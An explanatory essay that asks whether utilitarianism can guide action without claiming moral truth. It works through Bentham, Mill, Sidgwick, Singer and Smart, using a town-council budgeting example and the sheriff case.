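# Can utilitarianism guide action without claiming to be a universal moral truth?

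## What would utilitarianism be without a claim to moral truth?

Utilitarianism is the view that the best action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Some utilitarians measure it by happiness, others by how far people get what they prefer. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed the classic versions in England between the 1780s and the 1870s.

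Many utilitarians think utilitarianism is true in roughly the way a claim in chemistry is true, so it would stay true even if everyone rejected it. Others think no moral theory is true in that way, but still recommend utilitarianism as a way to organize their moral intuitions, pursue an aim they happen to have, or settle arguments about public policy. Critics answer that a theory based on what some people care about cannot bind people who care about something else, and may add nothing to the concerns its supporters already have.

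### The parts of the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. The four central ideas are that only outcomes count, outcomes are measured by welfare, the welfare of different people adds up to a total, and everyone counts equally.

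Suppose a town council has £20,000 left and can either resurface a path in the park or buy hearing aids for 20 people. Resurfacing the path would give 400 walkers 1 unit of welfare each, while the hearing aids would give each recipient 30 units. The path would add 400 units in total and the hearing aids 600, so a utilitarian councillor votes for the hearing aids.

A councillor who counted people instead of adding up welfare would choose the path, by 400 people to 20, which is why the popular slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleads. Suppose the council promised the walkers their path last year. Many people would say that the promise matters in itself, but the utilitarian considers only the effects of breaking it. If each walker's disappointment costs a quarter of a unit, the total for the hearing aids drops by 100, to 500, which is still higher than the path's. If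 a local historian objects that the path is a fine piece of Victorian landscaping and deserves repair whether or not anyone enjoys it, the utilitarian adds nothing to the path's total. Finally, suppose there was no promise, and the 20 people live just outside the town boundary. Doubling the weight of residents' welfare would favour the path by 800 to 600, but the utilitarian gives everyone's welfare the same weight.

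The units are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Asking Jones what she would choose shows which of her own preferences is stronger, but not whether her preference is stronger than Smith's. All utilitarians face this problem, whatever they think about moral truth.

### Moral truth and its critics

None of this arithmetic settles what, if anything, makes it the right arithmetic to do. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realism denies this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* points out, realism is not itself a view about which acts are right, so a realist may be a utilitarian or may think utilitarianism monstrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates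 the contrast between realism and anti-realism with a diamond. Realists think moral facts are like the fact that the diamond is made of carbon, which doesn't depend on what people think, and unlike the fact that it is worth $1,000, which does.

Take the sentence "You ought to maximise welfare", and compare how people with different metaethical views would read it.

- Moral realists read it as an attempt to state a fact about what you ought to do, and nobody's opinion of the matter, yours included, makes it true or false.
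- Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements express attitudes or prescriptions instead of describing facts, so for them the sentence is closer to "Maximise welfare!" than to a report.
- Error theorists hold that moral statements try to describe moral facts and fail, because there are none; they think the sentence untrue, along with "You ought to keep your promises", much as an atheist thinks "God loves you" untrue.
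- Subjectivists hold that moral statements are true or false according to the attitudes of a person, and on the simplest version the sentence means "I approve of maximising welfare", which is true if the speaker does.
- Moral relativists hold that moral statements are true only relative to the standards of a person or culture, so the sentence might be true relative to a utilitarian's standards and false relative to those of a society built on family honour.

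Non-cognitivism, error theory and subjectivism are forms of anti-realism. Relativism can go with either side, for a reason that comes up below.

Philosophers define moral realism differently. In *The Many Moral Realisms*, Sayre-McCord (1986) requires only that some moral claims, literally construed, are literally true. Subjectivists pass that test because they take moral claims to report people's approval, and people do approve of things, so such reports can be literally true. The stricter definition, which requires moral truths to be independent of what anyone thinks or wants, suits the present question better because the utilitarians at issue base their theory on somebody's attitudes.

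### Three claims a utilitarian can give up

People who deny that utilitarianism is "a universal moral truth" may be denying quite different things. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, separates four questions that go by the name of realism. Two of them matter here: whether moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, and whether they have authority over people independently of what those people want. Readers often miss that second question, Finlay notes, though much of the debate turns on it. With a question about scope added, there are three claims that a utilitarian can keep or drop:

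- Independence: the theory is true independently of anyone's attitudes.
- Universality: the theory applies to everyone, so that every person's acts are right or wrong by it.
- Authority: the theory gives everyone a reason to comply, whatever they want. Philosophers call a reason of this kind a categorical reason.

Moral truth can be independent of people's attitudes without being universal. Imagine someone who believes that different castes have different duties, and that this is simply how the universe is. That person is a relativist, since what is right varies with the group, and also a realist, since nobody's attitudes make it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the opposite of relativism is absolutism, the view that moral truth does not vary with the person or group, and that objectivity is a separate matter.

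A moral standard can also be universal without being independent of attitudes. Suppose the right acts were those that one perfectly informed spectator would approve of. Rightness would then depend on the spectator's attitude, but the same test would apply to everyone's acts.

The claim to authority causes the most trouble. Suppose moral wrongness is simply the failure to produce as much happiness as possible. Then whether an act is wrong is a matter of fact, and this holds for everyone's acts. A man who cares nothing for other people's happiness could accept all this and still ask why it should stop him. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that a real moral requirement would give him a reason independent of his desires. Mackie also thought that no such reasons exist, and so concluded that moral claims are untrue, a view he called "error theory". A utilitarian can escape that conclusion by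 dropping the claim to authority, but then a person can sensibly say, "I know it is wrong, but that is nothing to me."

A utilitarian who drops all three might be a nurse who wants everyone in the world to fare as well as possible and gives away a third of her salary to that end. She counts her own welfare no more than anyone else's. It does not follow that her neighbour, who wants to breed orchids, has any reason to join her. The word "universal" blurs the question of whose welfare counts with the question of who has a reason to promote it. "Universal consequentialism", one of the eleven claims of classic utilitarianism, means that the consequences for all people or sentient beings matter. It leaves open who has a reason to care about them.

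So the nurse can give up independence, universality and authority and still do the council's sum exactly as before. She is left with a hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who have a certain aim: if you want everyone to fare as well as possible, buy the hearing aids. Critics say that this lacks normative force, meaning that it gives the orchid-breeder no reason to comply and gives others no grounds to criticise him when he doesn't. They plainly have a point about the orchid-breeder, but it is much less clear that they have one about the nurse, since she already has the aim.

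### Four things to do with the theory

How much a utilitarian loses by dropping these claims depends on what she wants the theory for.

Someone who adopts utilitarianism without claiming it is true may want a criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right whether or not anyone can tell in advance. Or she may want a method to follow consciously when she makes a choice. Opponents often confuse the two and object that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act. But Bentham did not expect people to calculate before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick denied that people must always consciously aim at the end that supplies the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best method may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Similarly, a nurse who tried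 to work out the total welfare at stake at each bedside would lose time and make mistakes, and her patients would do better if she followed the ward's rules. Her choice of method depends on her aim and on facts about human error, so it requires no further moral truth.

Utilitarianism could also be a personal goal. In the forum thread *Moral realism vs. anti-realism*, one contributor says they no longer think an obligation to maximise utility is consistent with anti-realism, but they still use utility as a guide to what fits their own preferences. The guidance is only partial, because the contributor also rejects strict maximising on the ground that nobody has a coherent way to measure utility across persons. A realist could make the same objection, since it doesn't depend on whether there are moral truths.

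Lastly, a group can adopt utilitarianism as a public standard that its members openly use to judge laws and policies, whatever principle they use in private life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* says that utilitarians evaluate laws, policies and moral codes as well as individual actions. A councillor can argue for the hearing aids on grounds of total welfare and still spend her own money on her children. Proposals for public life also need not assume that there are moral truths. Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, denies in his dissertation that there are any, and argues on that basis that people would be wise to change how they think and talk about moral matters.

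Utilitarianism comes closest to claiming moral truth when used as a criterion of rightness, because saying what makes acts right appears to be a claim about rightness. It can be a personal goal if just one person holds it, and a public standard if enough people have some reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ.

### Who counts as a utilitarian

Some people think that a person who rejects moral truth cannot be a utilitarian. They argue that a utilitarian believes you ought to maximise welfare even if you don't want to, and that people who disagree are mistaken. On this view, someone who merely wants welfare to be as great as possible, and wants others to want it too, has a preference. It may be a noble preference, but it is the same kind of thing as a taste for collecting stamps. Such a person may act just as a utilitarian does without holding a utilitarian's beliefs.

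The blog post *Is moral anti-realism immoral?* (2013) reports a related objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. Anti-realists act as if people matter because people matter to them, but Chappell says this is not the same as believing that people matter in and of themselves. The distinction is fair, but an anti-realist's concern can still be for other people. The nurse looks after her patients because she cares about them, not to satisfy a preference of her own. She can want them to fare well for their own sake without holding any theory about what makes it true that they matter.

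On the other side, people who would extend the label point out that none of the eleven claims in the encyclopedia's list mentions realism, and that some famous utilitarians were not realists. R. M. Hare combined utilitarianism with expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, and Elstein defends that combination in a thesis on Hare's theory. J. J. C. Smart also based a utilitarian system on non-cognitivism. Smart (1961) observed in *An outline of a system of utilitarian ethics* that non-cognitivism implies that our ultimate ethical principles depend on our ultimate attitudes and preferences. A definition that excludes both Hare and Smart is far from how philosophers use the word.

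Still, the answer should depend on the kind of anti-realism. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, works out which metaethical views commit a person to anything about right and wrong. Traditional non-cognitivism does not, because the claim that people use "wrong" to condemn things leaves open what to condemn. A non-cognitivist can therefore condemn exactly those acts that fail to maximise welfare. Relativists, however, take on moral commitments once they fill in the details. If the standards that count for me are utilitarian, and I know it, I must accept that an act is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise welfare. Such a relativist asserts the utilitarian criterion outright, and the same reasoning applies to a subjectivist with utilitarian attitudes.

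Error theorists are in a worse position. The simplest error theory holds that nothing is morally required and therefore that nothing is wrong. This contradicts the utilitarian criterion, which says that acts are wrong if they fail to maximise welfare, since many acts do fail to. It also contradicts every other theory of the form "an act is wrong just in case it has such-and-such a feature". Schroeder describes a subtler version, on which all talk of right and wrong rests on a false presupposition, for instance that God prefers a certain code of conduct. This version contradicts no particular moral theory, but someone who holds it can hardly say which acts are wrong, just as someone who has said that Jones never smoked can hardly say when Jones gave up. Error theorists must therefore decide what to do with moral thinking, and some choose to adopt utilitarian rules.

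The objection to the label therefore succeeds only against error theorists who claim to believe the utilitarian criterion, since they cannot do so consistently. They can still have the nurse's goal or vote for the councillor's standard. In what follows, "utilitarian" means anyone who ranks acts or policies by total welfare, counting everyone equally, whatever that person believes about moral truth.

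## Did the early utilitarians think their principle needed an objective basis?

Of the three classic utilitarians, only Sidgwick clearly thought the principle needed an objective basis. Bentham thought it could not be proved and did not need to be. Mill offered something he called a proof, but he attributed the principle's hold on people to a feeling. Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, was not a moral realist when he started out in the 1970s, but he had adopted Sidgwick's view by 2014.

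### Bentham's dilemma

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defines the principle of utility as the principle of judging every action, including every measure of government, by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. He says it cannot be proved directly, because people use it to prove everything else in morals and a chain of proofs has to start somewhere.

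He also thinks nobody needs a proof of the principle. He says most people already judge most acts by their effects on happiness, without noticing it, and that anyone who argues against the principle ends up relying on it by objecting that following it would cause harm.

This last claim is false, as one of Bentham's own stories helps to show. Alexander Wedderburn, a lawyer who later became Lord Chancellor, called the principle dangerous. In a note of 1822, Bentham granted that the remark was shrewd and true, because the principle is dangerous to any government run for the happiness of one ruler and a few hangers-on. Wedderburn had a lot to lose, with £25,000 a year and the right to make appointments to 500 church livings. A man in that position can reject the principle for the sake of his own happiness without appealing to anyone else's. A councillor who insists on keeping the promise to the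 walkers because it was a promise doesn't rely on the principle either.

Bentham then turns to the person who would rather go by his own approval and disapproval, whatever the consequences. Suppose a councillor wants to ban Sunday football from the park because it disgusts him. Bentham asks whether this feeling sets the standard for everybody or whether each person's feeling is a standard only for that person. If the councillor's feeling binds everybody, he is a despot. If each person has a separate standard, Bentham calls the result "anarchial". The same match is then right by the players' feelings and wrong by the councillor's, and it may become right by his tomorrow just because his mood has changed. Once one man has said he likes it and another has said he doesn't, they have nothing left to argue about.

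Bentham thought most rival theories only gave a grander name to the writer's own likes and dislikes. In a long note to his second chapter, he makes this objection to writers who appeal to a moral sense, common sense, the law of nature or an eternal and immutable rule of right. He thought people who claimed to have objective moral truth were often on the way to becoming despots, so he did not look to it for protection against despots.

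Bentham has to explain why the dilemma doesn't also apply to a utilitarian who claims no more than a sentiment, because in another note he calls the principle of utility itself "a sentiment of approbation". He answers in the second chapter that a real principle points to some external consideration to guide people's feelings. The councillor's disgust is based on nothing beyond itself. The utilitarian's sentiment responds to happiness, about which other people can collect evidence, so the verdict doesn't depend on the utilitarian's mood. Two councillors who share this sentiment may disagree over whether the hearing aids would add 600 units or 300, and a survey of deaf residents could change one councillor's mind.

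Plenty of other standards pass this test, though. The historian who wants the path repaired as Victorian landscaping points to an external consideration. So do followers of what Bentham calls the principle of asceticism, who approve of acts because they reduce happiness. Bentham replies that if a tenth of mankind followed asceticism consistently, they would turn the earth into a hell within a day. This is a strong reason to reject asceticism for someone who already objects to suffering. People who share an external standard can use it to argue with each other, but it gives an outsider no reason to adopt it.

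The utilitarian has a better defence in Bentham's distinction between where a moral sentiment comes from and what a person can say for it when addressing the community. Bentham cares about the second. He writes "I do not know: I do not care" about whether people ever get their moral ideas from anything but utility. The councillor's disgust gives the footballers no reason to stop, but an injury to their neighbours would, because it concerns somebody besides the speaker. If the match harms nobody, Bentham tells the man who detests it that "it is for you to get the better of your antipathy".

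This makes the utilitarian much less despotic than the councillor, because the utilitarian counts the footballers' happiness along with her own. But the charge of despotism partly applies to her too, because the 400 walkers who lose their path can accept that the council counted them fairly and still ask why they should care about the total.

### Mill on the feeling of duty

In the third chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill asks what gives a moral standard its binding force. He says the question arises for every standard whenever people have to rest morality on a basis they are not used to, and he treats it largely as a question about motives. Some motives are external, such as the hope of other people's favour or the fear of God's displeasure. The internal motive is conscience, which Mill describes as a painful feeling in the mind that comes with breaking a duty. He calls this feeling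 the "ultimate sanction" of all morality.

Some moralists of the time thought a feeling too flimsy for the job. They expected a person to obey more reliably if he believed that duty was a "transcendental" fact, part of a reality outside anyone's mind. Mill's reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaving aside reward and punishment, what moves a person to do his duty is his own feeling, and it moves him exactly as much as it is strong.
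2. Religion works the same way. Nobody believes in objective duty more firmly than the devout believe in God, yet apart from hopes of heaven and fears of hell, their belief affects what they do only through religious feeling.
3. A belief that duty is objective can therefore make people more obedient only by keeping the feeling alive. The transcendental moralist must be worried that someone who thinks "this is only a feeling in my own mind" will try to get rid of it when it becomes inconvenient.
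4. But people who believe that duty is objective also get rid of inconvenient feelings. Moralists of every school complain of how easily people silence their consciences, and many who ask "Need I obey my conscience?" have never heard of the principle of utility.
5. So the belief does not secure obedience, and utilitarians lose nothing by doing without it.

The first three steps are reasonable. The fourth shows that believing in objective duty isn't enough to stop people from silencing their consciences, but the conclusion needs a stronger claim. Even if believers often silence their consciences, unbelievers may do so more often. Only comparing the two groups could settle the question, and psychologists have since run experiments on it.

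Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought the belief did matter. In his experience, moral approval comes with the conviction that the act is "really" right and that anyone who disapproves of it is mistaken. Without that conviction some feeling may remain, but he calls it merely "quasi-moral". His example is a habitually truthful man who becomes convinced that telling the truth would be wrong in his peculiar circumstances. The man still shrinks from lying, though in a different way and less strongly. This is poor evidence against Mill, because the man has changed his mind about which act is right. A utilitarian who stops believing in moral truth, like the nurse, need not change her mind about that.

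Mill admits that the internal sanction does not motivate people who lack the feeling, but he adds that no other morality motivates them either, except through external rewards and punishments. This is a fair point about motives, but a realist might say that the orchid-breeder has a reason to give money away even if nothing will ever move him to do it. Mill barely discusses this possibility in his chapter.

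Mill also admits that education can attach conscience to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. Strict parents could teach a child to feel guilty about working on Sundays, so such feelings are no argument for utilitarianism in particular. He therefore adds that people naturally desire to be in unity with their fellow creatures. This desire grows as society makes them more dependent on each other, and it gives a utilitarian conscience a natural basis. Mill's claim is about psychology and could be true whether or not there are moral facts.

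### What Mill's proof proves

Mill did not conclude that choosing a first principle is a matter of taste. Mill says in his opening chapter that questions about ultimate ends allow no proof in the ordinary sense, but denies that accepting an answer must depend on "blind impulse, or arbitrary choice". He proposes a larger sense of "proof", in which one offers considerations that could lead a thinking person to accept or reject the principle. Mill gives his in the fourth chapter:

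1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all of them taken together.
4. People desire nothing except happiness. If they seem to desire virtue or money for its own sake, that is because it has become part of their happiness.
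5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of conduct.

G. E. Moore made the most famous objection to Mill's argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He objected that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring. Sidgwick attacked the other steps. Mill needs to show that each individual ought to aim at the general happiness, but Sidgwick pointed out that people can each desire a different part of it without anyone desiring the whole. Each of the 20 deaf people may want a hearing aid without any of them wanting all 20 to have one. Sidgwick also denied that people desire only pleasure.

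On a more modest reading, Mill avoids some of this. He writes that desire is *evidence* of what is desirable, not that the two words mean the same, and it is hard to see what other evidence he could offer someone who asks whether happiness is worth having. As for the step to the general happiness, Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of them must be a good too. He did not mean that every person's happiness is a good to every other person.

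On this reading, the argument supports a claim about what to count. We can learn what makes people's lives go well by looking at what they want for its own sake, which includes happiness, whether or not it includes other things. That is useful to the nurse, who already wants everyone to fare well, but the orchid-breeder can accept all of it without adopting that goal.

### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick thought that only a further moral truth could fill the gap in Mill's proof, and he believed he could see one. He first argued that "ought" does not report a feeling. Suppose "Truth ought to be spoken" just meant that I approve of truthfulness. Then my neighbour could report his disapproval by saying "Truth ought not to be spoken", and our contradictory sentences would state compatible facts. This argument works against the simplest subjectivism, but a non-cognitivist can escape it by saying that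 the two speakers express clashing attitudes and report nothing. Sidgwick concluded that the idea of "ought" is too elementary to define, and that a correct judgement about what ought to be is one that all rational beings who judge truly would share.

The truths Sidgwick finds self-evident are very abstract:

- Justice: it cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different people. There has to be some other difference between them.
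- Prudence: a person should care as much about a future moment of life as about the present one, apart from differences in certainty.
- Benevolence: each person should regard anyone else's good as much as his own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

Sidgwick derives the principle of benevolence from two intuitions: that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view "of the Universe", and that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally. He finds these as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. He doesn't find "I ought to keep my promises" evident in the same way, and thinks it needs a justification. To get from benevolence to utilitarianism, he still has to show that the good is happiness, which he does with a separate and less direct argument.

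Hurka (2014) objects that Sidgwick's axioms seem intuitive only if we read them as holding "other things equal". Most people will agree that I ought not to prefer my own lesser good to someone else's greater good if nothing else is at stake, but they may not agree if producing the greater good means breaking a promise. With that qualification, the axiom no longer leads to utilitarianism, because people who think promises matter in themselves can accept it as one duty among several. Hurka adds that Sidgwick rejected the duty to keep promises because it was vague in the same way.

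Sidgwick saw part of the problem. He concedes that his reasoning shows someone who already believes in several moral principles that benevolence is one axiom, but not that it is the only or supreme one. So he adds that common-sense rules about truth and justice are vague and conflict with each other, that some higher principle is needed to settle the conflicts, and that people tend to turn to utility. *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton 2010) explains that scholars still dispute how these two arguments fit together. John Rawls took Sidgwick to be seeking reflective equilibrium, which people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. Singer argued in 1974 that Sidgwick relied on the axioms to justify utilitarianism, and that the appeal to common sense was for people who already trusted it.

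### The conflict with egoism

An egoist is harder to persuade. If he says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can answer that everyone else's is equally good from that point of view. But the egoist may say only that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him*, and Sidgwick can find no proof that the egoist is wrong. Sidgwick accepts that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, and that a person cares about his own life in a way he doesn't care about other people's. He also accepts that it is irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness, so he finds both egoism and benevolence compelling. He calls the conflict between them "the profoundest problem in Ethics", as quoted in Roberts's *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*.

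Moore thought it absurd to call egoism rational, and complained that Sidgwick never explains what "the ultimate rational end for himself" means. The complaint is reasonable, but an egoist can avoid talk of private goods by saying that each person ought to aim at his own happiness. Sidgwick does raise a difficulty for the egoist when he asks why anyone should give up a pleasure today for a greater one in ten years. If a person is only a series of connected feelings, as Hume thought, he may have no more reason to make sacrifices now for his own later feelings than for a stranger's. If so, egoism needs justifying as much as benevolence does, though neither is refuted.

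A God who rewarded the dutiful would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, since doing one's duty would always be in one's interest. Sidgwick searched his intuitions but found none that such a God exists. Without some such guarantee, he writes, people would still have reason to do their duty in ordinary cases, where it agrees with self-interest. Sympathy and education would still make them want others to follow rules that promote the general happiness. But in a real conflict, reason would support both sides and so stop being a motive for either, and the stronger "non-rational impulses" would decide what people did.

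The nurse who gives away a third of her salary is probably in such a conflict. If so, Sidgwick's self-evident axiom does not settle what she should do, and she acts on sympathy, as Mill would have said. Sidgwick also has little to offer someone who looks inward and finds no unconditional "ought". He suspects that few people are like that, but to anyone who is, he says, "there is no more to be said". J. J. C. Smart later kept most of Sidgwick's theory but replaced the axiom with an attitude of benevolence.

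### Peter Singer's change of view

Singer studied at Oxford under R. M. Hare, the non-cognitivist utilitarian, and at first did not rely on moral realism. In a 1973 article he argued that philosophers were wasting their time debating whether one can derive "ought" from "is". You can define "moral" so that facts about welfare settle what is moral, but then a person can ask why he should be moral. Or you can define it so that a moral judgement always guides the speaker's actions, but then no fact about welfare forces him to make one. Neither definition closes the gap between the facts and what a person does.

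In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer argues that to think ethically is to take a universal point of view, from which other people's interests count as much as one's own, and that this leads to utilitarianism unless someone can give a good reason to go beyond it. In the last chapter, he asks why anyone should think ethically. He finds no argument that would persuade every rational person to do so, but suggests that people who live for something larger than themselves tend to find their lives more meaningful.

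By the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, in 2011, Peter Singer was open to the idea of objective moral truth, and in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended it. Derek Parfit's work was a major influence. Suppose a man will be in agony next year unless he takes a pill today, but even after careful thought he has no desire now to avoid the agony. If all reasons come from present desires, he has no reason to take the pill. Parfit found this incredible, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer agree. The example is good, but it supports Sidgwick's axiom of prudence much more directly than his axiom of benevolence. A person could accept that the man has a reason to spare himself agony but deny that he has a reason to spare a stranger.

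De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to defend benevolence. They argue that natural selection would have favoured people who looked after themselves and their relatives, so humans would tend to find self-interest reasonable whether or not it is. It would not have favoured equal concern for strangers. They conclude that evolution undermines the intuition behind egoism but not the one behind benevolence, which would resolve Sidgwick's conflict between the two. Sidgwick had already claimed that no theory of the origin of moral ideas had shown that his axioms came from causes likely to make them false.

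Guy Kahane, in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), replied that the argument defeats itself, because evolution also explains why people think suffering is bad. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, utilitarians can no longer rely on that one. If there is some way to rescue it, egoists and devoted parents may be able to defend their own beliefs the same way. A simpler objection is that even if evolution cannot explain why some people accept the benevolence axiom, a mixture of sympathy, upbringing and a taste for consistency might, whether or not the axiom is true.

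Singer's practical advice hardly changed. In the 1970s he argued that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor and that animal suffering counts, and he still argued for both after 2014. But he now bases welfare on happiness rather than on satisfied preferences, which Hare's method had led him to count. He can also now tell an egoist that she is mistaken about her reasons, while in 1979 he could only suggest that she might find a more generous life more worth living.

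## Can utilitarianism rest on benevolence alone?

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher, thought utilitarianism could rest on benevolence alone, so long as nobody expected it to win over everyone. He published his system in 1961 and revised it for *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), where it comes before a long attack on utilitarianism by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. Because Smart treats Sidgwick's axioms as expressions of an attitude, he accepts that he cannot prove them.

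### What Smart expects of his audience

The attitude is generalised benevolence, the wish that all people, or all sentient beings, fare well. Smart assumes that it is already present "in any group with whom it is profitable to discuss ethical questions", and doesn't try to create it in his readers. He suggests that only tradition, superstition or bad philosophy keeps many benevolent people from accepting utilitarianism. He thinks that once they clear these away, they will find that the utilitarian principle expresses something they already want.

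People also want things for themselves, but Smart thinks selfish wishes are no use as a basis for discussion. Where they conflict with the general happiness, different people's wishes conflict with each other and largely cancel out. He distinguishes benevolence, which means counting oneself as one person among the rest, from altruism, which means putting others first. Two altruists who each insist that the other go through a door first will never get through it.

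Part of this is safe by definition, because Smart can dismiss an audience without benevolence as not worth talking to. The rest is plausible, since few people are indifferent to whether strangers suffer. But utilitarianism needs more than benevolence. Smart points out that a utilitarian makes two judgements, one about which consequences are better and another about which act to do. W. D. Ross, who believed in several basic duties, could accept the first and reject the second. A councillor who thinks like Ross, and is as benevolent as her utilitarian colleague, may agree that the hearing aids would do more good and still vote to keep the promise about the path.

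Benevolence also leaves open what to maximise. Smart imagines parents who can send four equally able sons to a middling private school, or send one to Eton and three to an uninspiring grammar school. He assumes that a boy is happier at a grander school. One parent may prefer great happiness for one son and the other moderate happiness for all four, even though they agree on the facts and are equally benevolent. Smart also prefers a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, but says he would not know how to argue with someone who disagreed. He replies that such disagreements seldom matter, because most practical disputes are about what causes what. This reply is reasonable about schools but less so about birth control, where he admits that the choice between total and average happiness could affect what people ought to do.

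Some people are benevolent only toward their own tribe or the present generation. Smart can tell them that their vision is limited, but he concedes that they need not be confused or superstitious. His appeal therefore works on people whose benevolence is already general and outweighs their other concerns, while for everyone else it is one consideration among several.

### How to reason from an attitude

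Charles Landesman objected to the first edition that a non-cognitivist has no right to talk about the logical consequences of a moral principle. If "maximise welfare" only expresses an attitude, it is hard to see how anything could follow from it. Smart answers that attitudes can be consistent or inconsistent. Because snakes are reptiles, someone who boos snakes can consistently boo all reptiles too, but his attitudes clash if he cheers for reptiles. R. M. Hare, who thought that the logic of moral words led to utilitarianism, had already worked out relations of this kind between commands.

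Smart (1984), in *Ethics, Persuasion and Truth*, gives a more exact rule. An argument from a fact and a command to another command is valid if, whenever the fact is true and someone complies with the first command, that person also complies with the second. "All rabbits are mammals; get me a rabbit; so get me a mammal" passes. So does the councillor's reasoning:

1. Do whatever adds most to total welfare.
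2. Buying the hearing aids would add most to total welfare.
3. So buy the hearing aids.

Nobody has to call the first line true for the third to follow from it.

Conditional sentences are harder to explain, a difficulty called the Frege–Geach problem after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider "If breaking the promise is wrong, then talking the council into breaking it is wrong." A person can say this without disapproving of either act. Yet anyone who adds "Breaking the promise is wrong" can validly conclude that talking the council into it is wrong. If "wrong" expresses disapproval when it stands alone but not after "if", the word seems to change meaning partway through, and the argument should be invalid, like one that confuses river banks with savings banks. Smart eventually gave moral sentences the same formal logic as factual ones and explained their link to attitudes through how people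 use them. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have since tried to describe the state of mind of someone who accepts the whole conditional, for instance as one of ruling out certain combinations of beliefs and plans. Mark Schroeder worked out a very detailed version in 2008 and concluded that its drawbacks were probably too great. Philosophers still have no agreed solution. But the problem is just as serious for a non-cognitivist who believes in Ross's duties, so it is not a reason to prefer those duties to utilitarianism.

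### Does losing moral truth hurt rules more?

Smart thinks utilitarianism does rest on benevolence alone. In one example, a man dying on a desert island has a hoard of gold, and makes his companion promise to give it to the South Australian Jockey Club. Only the companion gets home, and he instead gives the gold to the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which badly needs an X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it does not harm the general practice of promising. Smart asks whether anyone could say the companion did wrong without being open to a charge of heartlessness.

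A realist like Ross can answer that the duty to keep promises is true whether we like it or not, and that our sympathy for the patients doesn't alter it. Smart says his appeal to the heart works only because he has assumed that there are no such truths. Without them, someone who sends the gold to the Jockey Club while people die of tumours must simply prefer obeying a rule to preventing misery, which Smart calls "rule worship". He makes the same charge against rule-utilitarians, who judge acts by rules that generally do good. He asks why, if they care about happiness, they would follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good.

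The charge of rule worship is a good one against rule-utilitarians, who say that they value rules for the sake of happiness. It is much weaker against someone who values keeping promises for its own sake, because Smart cannot tell him that he is missing a self-evident truth, as Sidgwick could tell a man who cared little for strangers. The companion might say that he cares about not betraying a man who trusted him, not about worshipping a rule. Smart could call him heartless and he could call Smart faithless, but on Smart's own theory both would be expressing attitudes.

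Smart more or less admits this. He considered the idea that benevolence is natural while our feelings about promises come from childhood training. But he saw that people may also have learned to approve of utilitarianism, and that being natural doesn't make a feeling correct. In his later book, Smart considers a bargain described by William James, in which millions live in lasting happiness on condition that one lost soul "on the far-off edge of things" suffers lonely torture. James thought that some special and independent emotion must make us recoil. Smart replies that benevolence is no more special or independent than James's feeling for justice, which gives the two feelings equal standing.

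The utilitarian keeps an advantage in argument. Ross counts doing good among his duties, so he has to explain why the promise should come before the X-ray machine. A utilitarian may care nothing for a promise as such, and then has nothing similar to explain. This advantage is greatest against rules that no longer matter to anyone except as rules. Smart says somebody could hold "Clasp your hands three times every hour" as a moral principle, though a very silly one. The advantage is smallest against principles of justice, and Smart concedes that persuasive arguments against those are harder to find. Giving up moral truth therefore weakens rules that had nothing else to support them, but does little damage to rules that people care about.

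### The sheriff and the innocent man

Smart took the hardest case about justice from H. J. McCloskey. The sheriff of a small town can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Utilitarians usually reply that someone might find out and that people would then lose respect for the law, with worse results than the riots. McCloskey could always strengthen the story, for instance by giving the sheriff excellent evidence that nobody will ever find out. Smart agrees that a consistent utilitarian must then say that the sheriff ought to frame the man.

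McCloskey had written that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian he knew who was "happy" to accept this. Smart mildly objected to the word. He hoped that such a case would never occur, and he thought we should dislike and fear a sheriff who could bring himself to do it. A utilitarian might even prefer to be too squeamish for the job, since a man tough enough to kill the innocent for good reasons could also do a lot of harm when his reasons were bad. But Smart wasn't happy with the opposite conclusion either, because it requires the sheriff to let hundreds of people die in pain.

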